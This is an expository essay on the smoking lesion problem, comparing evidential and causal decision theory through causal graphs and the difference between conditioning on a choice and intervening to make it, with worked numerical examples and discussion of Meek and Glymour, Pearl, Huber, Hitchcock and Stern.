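# The smoking lesion problem in causal graphs: conditioning on a choice and intervening to make it

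## The smoking lesion as a common-cause graph

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In the story, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but smoking does them no harm. An inborn lesion inclines its carriers to smoke and also tends to give them cancer. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking, fears cancer and cannot tell whether they have the lesion should smoke.

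One answer is that they may as well smoke, since smoking is pleasant and harmless. The other is that smoking would be bad news, since a smoker probably has the lesion and a person with the lesion may well get cancer. Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility given that the act is performed, and in its simplest form it counts against smoking here. Causal decision theory, the family of rules that evaluate an act only by what it would cause, favours smoking.

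Starting in the 1990s, several authors restated this dispute using causal graphs, which distinguish learning that someone smokes from making them smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with proposing this approach in 1994, and lists Judea Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock among those who developed it.

### Where the story comes from

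Outside the thought experiment, smoking does cause lung cancer. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher thought the evidence did not yet show this. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he suggested that smoking and cancer "might be largely influenced by a common cause", a person's genes. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a textbook on rational choice, tobacco companies promoted the same explanation because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking.

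*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts that the hypothesis failed at the time because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, too fast for genetic change to explain. A study of identical twin pairs in which only one twin smoked did find more lung cancer among the smokers, but it appeared in 1996, long after the argument was over. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) find the smoking example so misleading that they replace it with one about a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and also draws its hosts to cats. Their agent has to decide whether to stroke a kitten, but the structure of the problem is the same.

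### The graph and its probabilities

A causal graph is a diagram without loops in which an arrow from one variable to another marks direct causal influence. The smoking lesion needs three variables, each with the values yes and no. One arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

The graph has no arrow from smoking to cancer, and this is its key assumption. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, remarks that the substantive assumptions of such a diagram lie in its missing links, each of which denies a direct influence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds an arrow from smoking to cancer for generality, but notes that many versions have none. The version without the arrow is a cleaner test because the correlation is then the only possible reason against smoking.

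We need a further assumption, the causal Markov condition, to get from arrows to probabilities. Under this condition, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The lesion is the only direct cause of cancer in this graph, and cancer does not affect smoking. So if we already know whether a person has the lesion, learning that the person smokes does not change the probability of cancer. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that neither is evidence about the other once we know whether the lesion is present.

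The condition is not a logical truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of its standing. Pearl presents it as a theorem about deterministic systems whose unlisted influences are independent, whereas Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat it as something like an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables. The condition can fail when a variable is too coarse, though the thought experiment stipulates that this does not happen. Suppose the lesion came in different sizes, and larger ones caused both a stronger urge to smoke and more cancer, but the graph recorded only "present" or "absent". Smoking would then be evidence about the lesion's size, and so about cancer, even to someone who knew that the lesion was there.

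With the condition in place the probabilities break into simple pieces. For any three variables whatever, the probability of a full combination of values is

P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion, smoking)

The Markov condition removes smoking from the last factor, since the lesion screens it off:

P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

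This is the factorisation of the joint distribution along the graph. Each variable contributes one factor, which is its probability given its direct causes.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000, half the people carry the lesion. Among carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Half the carriers and 10% of the non-carriers get cancer, and within each group the rate is the same whether or not they smoke. So 400 carriers smoke (200 get cancer) and 100 abstain (50 get cancer), while 100 non-carriers smoke (10 get cancer) and 400 abstain (40 get cancer). The person deciding whether to smoke values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100, and their credences, or degrees of belief, match these frequencies.

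### Conditioning on smoking

Evidential decision theory gives an act x the expected utility

Σ P(y|x) × U(x, y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and U(x, y) is the utility of doing x and getting y. The weight P(y|x) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x.

Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the people who smoke. Of these 500 people, 210 get cancer, a probability of 0.42. Of the 500 who abstain, 90 get cancer, a probability of 0.18. Smoking therefore has an expected utility of 10 − 42 = −32, which is 14 lower than the −18 for abstaining.

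The lesion accounts for all of the difference in cancer risk between smokers and abstainers. The probability of having it is 0.8 for a smoker and 0.2 for an abstainer, and it adds 0.4 to the probability of cancer. The difference in risk is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the difference between 0.42 and 0.18. With cancer valued at −100, the added risk counts 24 units against smoking, while the pleasure is worth only 10. A person who valued smoking at more than 24 would smoke even by this calculation.

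This calculation does not use the graph's arrows. If smoking itself caused cancer, and the risk were 0.42 for smokers and 0.18 for abstainers, the conditional probabilities would be the same, and so would the advice. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that, under the evidential rule, it should make no difference whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a predisposition to it. Believing the tobacco companies' story would therefore have given smokers who followed that rule no reason to keep smoking.

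### Intervening to make someone smoke

An intervention, in the technical sense, is a setting of a variable from outside that overrides its usual causes in the graph. Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x is do(x), although the 1995 paper still has "set". Causal decision theory comes in several formulations. The one that fits a graph most directly gives an act the expected utility

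Σ P(y|do(x)) × U(x, y)

Only the weight has changed. To find it, start from the factorisation and delete the factor for smoking, P(smoking | lesion), which describes how people ordinarily come to smoke. Then fix smoking at "yes" wherever it still appears, and leave every other factor alone. What remains is

P(lesion, cancer | do(smoking)) = P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Deleting the factor removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking in the graph. Pearl justifies leaving the other factors unchanged by treating each factor as a description of a separate mechanism. Forcing a variable to take a value overrides that variable's mechanism without disturbing the others. If an outside force makes someone smoke, that doesn't change whether they have the lesion or how the lesion affects their lungs.

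The probability of cancer after the intervention is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Forcing the person to abstain also gives 0.30, because the same two factors remain. The expected utilities are 10 − 30 = −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining. Smoking is now better by 10, the value of its pleasure, and would be better for any positive value.

The next table shows where conditioning and intervening differ. Its first column of figures gives the original probability of each combination occurring together with smoking, so the column sums to 0.50, the overall probability of smoking.

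| Combination | Together with smoking | Conditioning on smoking | do(smoking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, cancer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Lesion, no cancer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| No lesion, cancer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| No lesion, no cancer | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Conditioning divides every entry by 0.50, while intervening divides each entry by the probability of smoking given that row's lesion status, which is 0.8 in the top two rows and 0.2 in the bottom two. Conditioning therefore keeps the observed ratio of four carriers to every non-carrier among smokers. Under the intervention, carriers are as common among smokers as in the whole population, as they would be in a randomised trial that could assign people to smoke by coin toss.

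This kind of calculation needs the graph. Everitt and colleagues note that do(x) has no meaning for a bare probability distribution, because the distribution alone doesn't determine which factor to delete. If smoking caused cancer and nothing in the graph caused smoking, deleting the factor for smoking would leave the risks at 0.42 and 0.18, and the person should abstain under both the causal and the evidential rule.

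### When the two calculations agree

That last case is an instance of something general. For either act, the two cancer probabilities are

P(cancer | act) = Σ P(cancer | lesion, act) × P(lesion | act)

P(cancer | do(act)) = Σ P(cancer | lesion, act) × P(lesion)

with each sum running over the presence and absence of the lesion. The formulas differ in one place only. Conditioning uses the probability of the lesion given the act, and intervening uses the probability of the lesion as it stood beforehand.

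Without the arrow from the lesion to smoking, the act has no causes in the graph. Smoking does not affect the lesion either, so the Markov condition makes the two independent. P(lesion | act) then equals P(lesion), and the formulas for conditioning and intervening coincide. In the example, half the carriers and half the non-carriers would smoke. Cancer would develop in 125 of the 250 smoking carriers and 25 of the 250 smoking non-carriers, or 150 of 500 smokers, so conditioning would also give 0.30. This agreement depends on the graph being complete. If an omitted factor influenced both smoking and cancer, the correlation would return even though the graph showed no arrow into smoking.

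According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who believe that their own act is an intervention will think the graph without the arrow correctly describes their case, and both rules will then lead them to the same choice. Whether people who deliberate are entitled to that belief is disputed.

### Newcomb's problem and the open question

Writers usually discuss the smoking lesion alongside Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that they would take both.

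The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that in both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does not cause. Abstaining correlates with having no lesion, and taking one box with the million being there. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, conditioning on the choice gives an expected $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. Intervening on the choice leaves the contents of the opaque box unchanged, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Opinion is much more divided on Newcomb's problem than on the smoking lesion. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, while Sjölander uses the smoking lesion as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial.

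Everyone can accept the arithmetic in both problems. A carrier can expect −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, and a non-carrier can expect 0 and −10, so smoking is better by 10 in both groups. Yet people who smoke fare worse than people who abstain, by 14 on average. An insurer who learned that a stranger smoked should put the stranger's risk of cancer at 0.42, while a health official who planned to make everybody smoke should expect a risk of 0.30. A person deciding whether to smoke has evidence about someone's lesion, like the insurer, and the power to settle whether someone smokes, like the official. The question is which calculation that person should use.

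## Meek and Glymour: one decision rule, two events

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's answer is that it depends on what happens when the person chooses. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), they argue that much of the debate over Newcomb-like problems is misplaced, because it turns on a difference between two events. One is an event E, such as smoking. The other is an action to bring E about. The two camps could therefore follow the same rule and choose whichever option has the highest conditional expected utility:

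Σ P(y|e) × U(e, y)

Here e is the event the person conditions on. The formula is the evidential calculation when e is "smoking", and it gives the causal verdict when e is "intervening to smoke".

According to Meek and Glymour, whom Reuben Stern quotes in *The Chances of Choices*, when causal decision theorists and their critics recommend different acts, they differ "about whether an action is an intervention". That would make the dispute factual. Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidentialists think otherwise. Meek and Glymour don't take a side. Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects the proposal, summarises it in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* as the suggestion that everyone should use the formula of Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the standard source for evidential decision theory.

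The diagnosis also applies to Newcomb's problem if the prediction and the choice have a common cause, such as the person's earlier state of mind. Taking one box is then evidence that the million is there, but intervening to take one box is not.

### Adding an intervention variable

Conditioning takes a probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it, as Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, puts the contrast. Meek and Glymour's device brings the two together by enlarging the distribution. It adds an intervention variable, which has no causes in the graph and can fix another variable's value or leave it alone:

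intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer

The new variable has three values. If it is "leave alone", smoking depends on the lesion as before, so 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. If it is "smoke", everyone smokes, and if it is "abstain", nobody does, regardless of who has the lesion.

The intervention variable must also have no direct effect on anything but smoking. Richard Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, gives the example of a drug that researchers give to athletes to find out how performance affects confidence. The drug weakens the muscles, but it also makes people anxious, so a fall in confidence would show little about the effect of performance. Cigarettes laced with a separate carcinogen would fail this requirement too. A company that gave free cigarettes only to carriers would fail the other requirement, because the lesion would then be a cause of the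 intervention.

The causal Markov condition now does the rest. The intervention variable has no direct causes to hold fixed, and it affects only smoking, so it is independent of the lesion. We can calculate the probability of cancer by ordinary conditioning:

P(cancer | intervention = smoke)
= Σ P(cancer | lesion, intervention = smoke) × P(lesion | intervention = smoke)
= Σ P(cancer | lesion) × P(lesion)
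= 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The sums run over the presence and absence of the lesion. The second line holds for any probabilities. The third uses the Markov condition twice, to infer that the lesion screens off the intervention from cancer and that the intervention is no evidence about the lesion.

Suppose outside influences make 100 of the 1,000 people smoke, make another 100 abstain, and don't affect the other 800. Half of each group are carriers.

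| Group | People | Carriers | Cancer cases | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, smoke | 400 | 320 | 168 | 0.42 |
| Left alone, abstain | 400 | 80 | 72 | 0.18 |
| Made to smoke | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Made to abstain | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.30 |

Every figure in the last column is an ordinary conditional probability from the same distribution. Someone who knew that a person smoked, but not why, would pool the two groups of smokers and put the risk at 198 in 500, or about 0.40.

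Smoking is evidence of the lesion, but once people know that they intervened to smoke, the fact that they smoke gives them no further evidence of it, because the intervention already made their smoking certain. Among smokers, the intervention and the lesion are still correlated, because 80% of those left alone are carriers but only 50% of those made to smoke.

The expected utilities are −20 for intervening to smoke and −30 for intervening to abstain, as in the causal calculation. The device also adds an option that the original problem lacked, which is to leave smoking alone. This option gives an even chance of smoking and a 0.30 risk of cancer, so its expected utility is 5 − 30 = −25. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, welcomes the addition because people often seem able to choose whether to interfere with the status quo.

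### Predicting with an incomplete graph

So far the person has known the whole graph. Meek and Glymour also consider work, recent in 1994, that extends the calculation to people with incomplete causal knowledge. Their framework comes from a book that Glymour wrote with Peter Spirtes and Scheines. Scheines explains that causal knowledge is usually incomplete because the three authors' methods start from facts about which variables are independent of which, and these facts often fit several graphs equally well.

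The smoking lesion is itself an example. Suppose researchers knew the frequencies of smoking, the lesion and cancer but none of the causal story, and could assume that they had left out no common cause. They would find that smoking and cancer are independent given the lesion. Three graphs imply exactly that:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

smoking → lesion → cancer

smoking ← lesion ← cancer

More data of the same kind would not help choose between the graphs. In the first and third, smoking has no effect on cancer, so intervening to make everyone smoke leaves the risk at 0.30. In the second, smoking produces the lesion, so the same intervention would give 80% of people the lesion and raise the risk to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

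A person who learns only that smoking does not cause the lesion can rule out the second graph. They can then rely on the prediction of 0.30 without knowing which of the other two graphs is correct, because both imply the same result for this intervention. The two graphs imply different results for some other interventions. For instance, removing the lesion would reduce cancer only if the first graph were correct.

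### Why the proposal is attractive

Evidential decision theory is based on the idea that people should do what makes good outcomes probable. Stern cites David Papineau's view that this idea needs no further justification, since everybody wants to be likely to get what they want. Causal decision theorists have had to reject the idea in some cases, including the smoking lesion.

Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, is sympathetic to causal decision theory but unwilling to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a case in which people get paid for being irrational. Meek and Glymour's proposal makes that dismissal unnecessary. In the example, people who smoke can expect to do 14 worse than people who abstain, but people who intervene to smoke can expect to do 10 better than people who intervene to abstain. If a choice is an intervention, a person can smoke and still be choosing the option they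 expect to leave them better off.

This is a real gain, but it requires the person's credences to reflect the independence in the graph. They do in the example, where the person knows the frequencies. Stern says that Meek and Glymour mention a version of the difficulty that arises when someone is unsure of the chances.

### Conditioning on something with probability zero

In the table's population, outside influences made some people smoke. Meek and Glymour's own set-up includes no such people, as Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*. Meek and Glymour treat the ordinary distribution as one in which the intervention variable already has the value "leave alone", and they regard the variable's other values as hypothetical, so "leave alone" has probability 1 and "smoke" has probability 0.

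The ordinary formula for a conditional probability would then divide 0 by 0, so the probability of cancer given an intervention to smoke would be undefined.

The graph still yields 0.30 for a hypothetical intervention. But Stern objects that evidential decision theory is concerned with what is likely given the person's actual act, whereas this calculation gives what would be likely if they did something they are certain not to do. Stern thinks this kind of supposition has more in common with existing versions of causal decision theory. One could treat conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it by division, so that it can have a value even when the act has probability zero. That value would still have to come from the causal assumptions in the graph.

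A better repair is to deny that the person is certain they won't intervene. The figures 0.42 and 0.18 describe people whose smoking had its usual causes. Someone can accept both figures for that group and still have some credence that they are about to intervene on their own smoking. Even a tiny credence is enough, because the intervention is independent of the lesion, so the answer stays at 0.30.

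This requires people to have credences about their own present choices. As Stern notes, Isaac Levi worried that having such credences is incompatible with deliberating. Evidentialists can't easily raise this objection, though, because conditioning on smoking also requires a credence that one will smoke.

### Huber's two constructions

Franz Huber makes the stronger claim that, in acyclic causal models, the probabilities that follow an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. In these models, equations determine the value of every variable that has causes in the model, so all the uncertainty lies in the variables that have none. An assignment of values to all of those variables is called a context. In the smoking lesion problem, a context would specify whether someone has the lesion and the value of every background factor that helps determine whether they smoke or get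 cancer.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, conditions on the act together with a context, and then averages over the contexts, using the probabilities they had before the act. Another version uses only the direct causes of the act. In the three-variable graph, smoking has just one, so the calculation is

Σ P(cancer | smoking, lesion) × P(lesion) = 0.30

Every term contains an ordinary conditional probability, but the weights are the probabilities of the lesion before the act. An evidentialist who conditions on smoking will replace them with P(lesion | smoking) and get 0.42 again. Huber argues for keeping the old weights because the person learns not only that they smoke but also that smoking has been *made* true, while the context stays as it was. This argument will persuade only someone who already regards the act as an intervention.

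The version with full contexts also leads to division by zero again, because if the equations always hold, a context that leads someone to abstain has zero probability of occurring together with smoking. Huber acknowledges the problem of undefined probabilities and assumes the usual precautions will deal with it.

Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* addresses the problem more directly. It starts from a prior distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability, including combinations that violate the equations, such as a person who smokes although their background factors lead to abstaining. Conditioning the prior on all the equations gives the ordinary distribution. For an intervention to smoke, Huber instead conditions the prior on the proposition that the person smokes and that every equation except the one for smoking holds. That proposition has a positive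 probability under the prior.

In the original population, 400 carriers and 100 non-carriers have backgrounds that lead them to smoke, while the backgrounds of the other 100 carriers and 400 non-carriers lead them to abstain. Conditioning the ordinary distribution on smoking discards the 500 abstainers, and 80% of those who remain are carriers. Huber's calculation keeps all 1,000 people but makes the abstainers smoke, so half are carriers and the risk is 0.30. Huber identifies this with David Lewis's imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility to a counterpart where the supposition is true.

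An evidentialist who is already certain that the equation for smoking holds cannot use this construction. For them, Huber's proposition is true exactly when they smoke, so conditioning on it gives 0.42.

Even without that certainty, conditioning on Huber's proposition yields 0.30 only if the prior makes the proposition equally probable in every context, so that someone whose background leads to abstaining is just as likely to smoke as someone whose background leads to smoking. If people instead follow their backgrounds 99% of the time under the prior, the carriers' share is 0.794 and the risk of cancer is still about 0.42. A prior that meets the equal-probability condition can serve as a formal starting point before anyone accepts the equation for smoking, but it is unlikely to describe what a person deciding whether to smoke believes.

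Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory. The argument relies on Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is that people should condition on everything they have learned. Huber thinks this normally includes the information that they bring about the act by themselves.

With an explicit intervention variable, an evidentialist can follow this advice without the peculiar prior. "An intervention made me smoke" is a different proposition from "I smoke", and if it has positive probability, ordinary conditioning on it gives 0.30. Evidentialists can accept that result without changing their rule, provided the person has reason to think the lesion played no part in the choice. If the lesion works by influencing what people choose, choosing to smoke does not by itself give them that reason.

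## Pearl and Hitchcock: how causation enters the decision rule

Meek and Glymour leave open whether people who choose are intervening. Judea Pearl thinks people deliberating should calculate as if they are intervening, whatever led them to the choice. His *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality* (2000), distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour viewed from outside. It has causes, so an observer can predict it and treat it as evidence about the person's motives. An action is an option someone is still considering. *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, a set of Pearl's lecture slides, contrasts a "compelled act" with a "free act" and repeats a verse from the book. According to the verse, evidence about the motives behind an act "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose it.

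The insurer who puts a smoker's risk of cancer at 0.42 is observing an act, while the smoker who is still deciding is comparing actions. On Pearl's view, the smoker should put the risk at 0.30 whether they smoke or not, and so they should smoke. Once they have smoked, their smoking is an act like anyone else's, and they should share the insurer's estimate unless they know more about why they smoked. They can foresee this before they choose, but Pearl's rule is to ignore it when choosing.

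### Remedies and treatments

Pearl argues that people who conditioned on their own choices would avoid remedies, because needing a remedy is bad news. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl gives the example of patients who avoid the doctor to make it less probable that they are seriously ill. People who reasoned this way would also tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are seriously ill. Ninety of them see a doctor, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy people. The illness kills 40% of the sick who stay at home and 10% of the sick who see a doctor. Then 9 of the 180 people who see a doctor die, or 5%, compared with 4 of the 820 who stay at home, or about 0.5%. Conditioning makes seeing a doctor look about ten times as dangerous as staying at home. But if everyone saw a doctor, 10 people would die, compared with 40 if everyone stayed at home.

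This is a good argument against conditioning on the choice alone. But real patients usually know their symptoms, and among people with the same symptoms, visiting the doctor may not be further evidence of illness. Conditioning on everything the patient knows would then also favour the visit. Evidentialists make a similar reply about the desire to smoke.

Pearl's slides contain a second argument, about what frequencies can establish. Of 80 patients, 40 took a drug:

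| Group | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks harmful for men and harmful for women, but helpful overall. Sex plays the role of the lesion, since it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Half the patients are men, so 40% of patients would recover if everyone were given the drug and 50% would recover if no one were, which means patients should not take it.

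Suppose the figures are the same, but the two groups are people with normal and high blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing people with the same blood pressure would hide that benefit, so the overall figures are the right ones to use, and patients should take the drug. Pearl concludes that the decision must rest on causal assumptions, because the statistics are identical in both cases. An evidentialist can agree that the table alone doesn't show what the drug does, but still deny that a patient who has studied the table should treat their own choice as a random draw from it.

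### What "settled this debate" assumes

Pearl writes in the 2021 note that research on causal inference over the previous three decades "has settled this debate" about which probabilities belong in the expected-utility formula. His answer is to calculate them from a structural causal model, in which equations determine each variable from its causes. He prefers this to David Lewis's account of what would have happened otherwise, which relies on judging how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Pearl doubts that people could make such comparisons in their heads and thinks they would disagree about similarity.

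Given a model, the theory can be used to calculate the result of an intervention, but the note assumes that a choice is an intervention. It begins with options that people describe by their immediate consequences, such as "paint the wall red", and writes each one as do(x). Someone who includes smoking among these options has already decided that the lesion's influence on the choice doesn't matter, which is what evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about.

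Pearl does not need this to be true of the choice's actual causes. In *Causation and decision* (2022), he recalls using an intervention variable in 1993, much like Meek and Glymour's, and soon abandoning it because the graph already had to contain the causal knowledge that gave the variable its meaning. Using do(x) also does not require that anyone be able to set x. Pearl wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides without imagining somebody moving the moon.

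So do(smoking) makes sense even for a person whose lesion completely determines what they choose. This avoids conditioning on an intervention that has probability zero, but it makes using do(x) to decide harder to justify. Schwarz points out that a robot can face a real decision even when its choice is fully determined and leaves no room for an intervention. The robot can use Pearl's method to work out what would follow from do(x), but it still needs a reason to base its decision on that rather than on what its choice would indicate.

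In his slides, Pearl describes free will as an illusion that needs a computational explanation, and asks whether the distortion it creates is harmless. It is fair to ask the same about the smoking lesion. Isaac Levi has a different reason for keeping prediction out of deliberation. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he argues that unconditional probabilities for one's own options play "no useful role in deliberation". Even if he is right, that isn't enough to establish Pearl's conclusion, because a person could decline to say how likely they are to smoke and still think that, if they do smoke, they probably have the lesion.

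### When an inclination matters

One of Pearl's own examples shows that averaging over interventions can discard information a person needs. Researchers compare two schools, A and B, using 400 randomly selected students. They assign 100 students to each school at random, and half of each group pass the final exam. They let the other 200 choose, and 100 pick each school, but all 200 fail.

Pearl suggests an explanation in which school A neglects mathematics, school B neglects history, and the exam requires both. If students choose the school that teaches what they are already good at, they never work on their weaker subject.

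On average the schools are equally good, since the pass rate is 50% under do(A) and under do(B). But about half of the students whom the researchers assigned to B would have chosen B anyway, and those students must have failed, like everyone else who chose B. For half of the group to pass, all the students who would have chosen A must have passed. The same reasoning applies to school A:

| | Attends A | Attends B |
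|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen A | Fails | Passes |
| Would have chosen B | Passes | Fails |

A student who is about to choose A should therefore switch to B. The intervention probabilities alone do not show this, because they mix students of both kinds. The calculation must use what would have happened to people who chose A if they had gone to B. In a 2022 editorial, Pearl puts such counterfactual questions on a third level, above observation and intervention, and objects that a framework limited to interventions cannot handle personalised decisions.

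In the smoking lesion problem, a person's inclination is also evidence about their risk of cancer, but it doesn't affect how smoking compares with abstaining. People who would ordinarily smoke have a 0.42 risk of cancer whether or not something makes them abstain, so smoking is worth −32 to them and abstaining −42. For people who would ordinarily abstain, the figures are −8 and −18. Smoking is better by 10 for both groups because it doesn't change their risk of cancer.

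Suppose one of the students is about to choose A, reads the results, and decides on B instead. The student now seems to be someone who chooses B, and everyone who chose B failed. Switching back to A does not help either.

Pearl's solution is that a student who takes the results into account is no longer comparable with the students in the study, who chose without considering them, so the data do not show how such a student would do. A student who ignores the results, perhaps out of confidence about exams, is still comparable and will probably fail. An observer can predict this, but the student faces no dilemma because the results play no part in the choice.

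This seems right, but a smoker can reason in the same way. If people in the population smoked out of habit and this smoker is choosing after carefully studying decision theory, the 0.42 may not apply to this smoker. An evidentialist could then recommend smoking without using do(x). The two sides still disagree in the case where the lesion also influences people who have studied the figures.

### Hitchcock on causation and deliberation

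Pearl takes causal knowledge as given and derives advice from it. Christopher Hitchcock has asked whether the order could be reversed. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* (1996), he notes that theories of causation and decision both run into misleading correlations, and that both remove them by dividing the possibilities into carefully chosen groups and looking at probabilities within each group.

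In the smoking lesion problem, the groups are carriers and non-carriers. A probabilistic theory of causation asks whether smoking raises the probability of cancer within them. It doesn't, since the risk is 0.5 for all carriers and 0.1 for all non-carriers, so smoking is not a cause. Causal decision theory uses the same groups to evaluate an act x:

Σ P(K) × Σ P(y|x, K) × U(x, y)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full description of how outcomes might depend causally on the available acts. The first sum runs over these hypotheses and the second over outcomes. For smoking this gives 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 0 = −20, the same value as the intervention calculation.

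On the usual view, causation comes first, and causal decision theory has its structure because people want to know what their acts will bring about. Hitchcock explores the reverse idea, that theories of causation get that structure from decision. A cause would then be, roughly, something worth doing for the sake of its effect. To avoid circularity, the underlying decision theory would have to choose the groups without relying on facts about what causes what. This is a demanding condition, since carriers were separated from non-carriers because the lesion causes cancer.

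In 2013 Hitchcock asked which causal relation deliberation requires. Suppose Ann throws a stone and breaks a window, and Ben would have broken it a moment later if she had not. Ann's throw caused the window to break, even though it would have broken anyway. Such cases of preemption are counterexamples to the simple theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

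Causal decision theory still gives sensible advice in these cases, even though, according to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, nearly all its classic versions are explicitly about what would happen if a person acted in various ways. If Ann only wants the window broken, and knows that Ben will break it otherwise, she has no need to throw. Hitchcock explains that "Ann broke the window" reports actual causation, a relation between particular events that is useful for assigning responsibility afterwards. A person who is still deciding needs to know what difference each option would make. UC Irvine's *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?* (2017) summarises a talk in which Hitchcock complained that most philosophical analyses concentrate on actual causation and so fit rational decision-making poorly. The arrows and probabilities in the smoking lesion graph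 are more useful for deciding, since they describe what smoking would or would not change.

### Crystal balls and time travel

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) applies Meek and Glymour's proposal to people with information about the future. He defends what he calls "causal decision metatheory", which is more advice about how to approach a decision problem than a rule for choosing. He advises people to use a causal model to make explicit what they assume about the causal structure and which question they are asking.

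The advice is useful when someone has exotic evidence, meaning evidence about something causally downstream of the choice still to be made. Most beliefs about the future are ordinary, such as knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter. *Decision and foreknowledge* gives this example and reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs that the future events themselves cause, as when someone looks into a working crystal ball.

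Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates Hitchcock's approach with a case in which smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

intervention → smoking → black lungs → cancer

In one example, an oracle tells a person who would enjoy smoking that their lungs will blacken. Some versions of causal decision theory still count the risk of cancer against smoking, because smoking would raise the chance of black lungs. But the person knows that their lungs will be black whatever they choose, and black lungs screen off smoking from cancer, so intervening to smoke is no further evidence of cancer. Hitchcock's method therefore recommends smoking.

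This holds only if the oracle has reported what will happen after the person's actual choice. The person should then suppose that they intervene, and condition on the news within the resulting distribution. If the oracle has instead reported what will happen without an intervention, intervening to abstain might still save their lungs. Hitchcock also mentions a third possibility, that the oracle has reported what a specific intervention would lead to, whether or not anyone carries it out. "Your lungs will blacken" could loosely express any of the three, and the right choice depends on which one the oracle meant.

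Hitchcock also analyses an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a time traveller can either send fire engines to the ancient Library of Alexandria or go back and steal a single book before the fire. The library is known to have burned down. Suppose that the traveller is equally likely to choose either option and that each would have an even chance of success if chosen. If the choice, the success of the engines and the success of the theft are all independent, there are eight equally probable combinations. Because the library burned down, the two in which the traveller sends fire engines that would succeed are ruled out. In two of the remaining six, the engines would have succeeded if sent.

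A theory that uses this one-in-three chance may recommend sending the engines, since a library is worth far more than one book. But given the record and an intervention to send them, the probability of saving the library is zero. Hitchcock's method therefore recommends the theft, which still has an even chance of success. Egan also thinks the traveller should choose the theft. Glymour suggested to Hitchcock that a successful rescuer might have hidden the books, leaving historians to presume that the fire destroyed them. If so, the record would not rule out a rescue.

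### Stern's birthweight case

Conditioning on exotic evidence can also make an intervention correlate with something it does not affect. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. The graph is

intervention → smoking → low birthweight ← genetic condition

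Before the oracle speaks, intervening to smoke is no evidence about the baby's genes. But smoking and the genetic condition both cause low birthweight, and learning about a shared effect can make its causes correlate. If smoking explains the low weight, there is less reason to suspect the condition.

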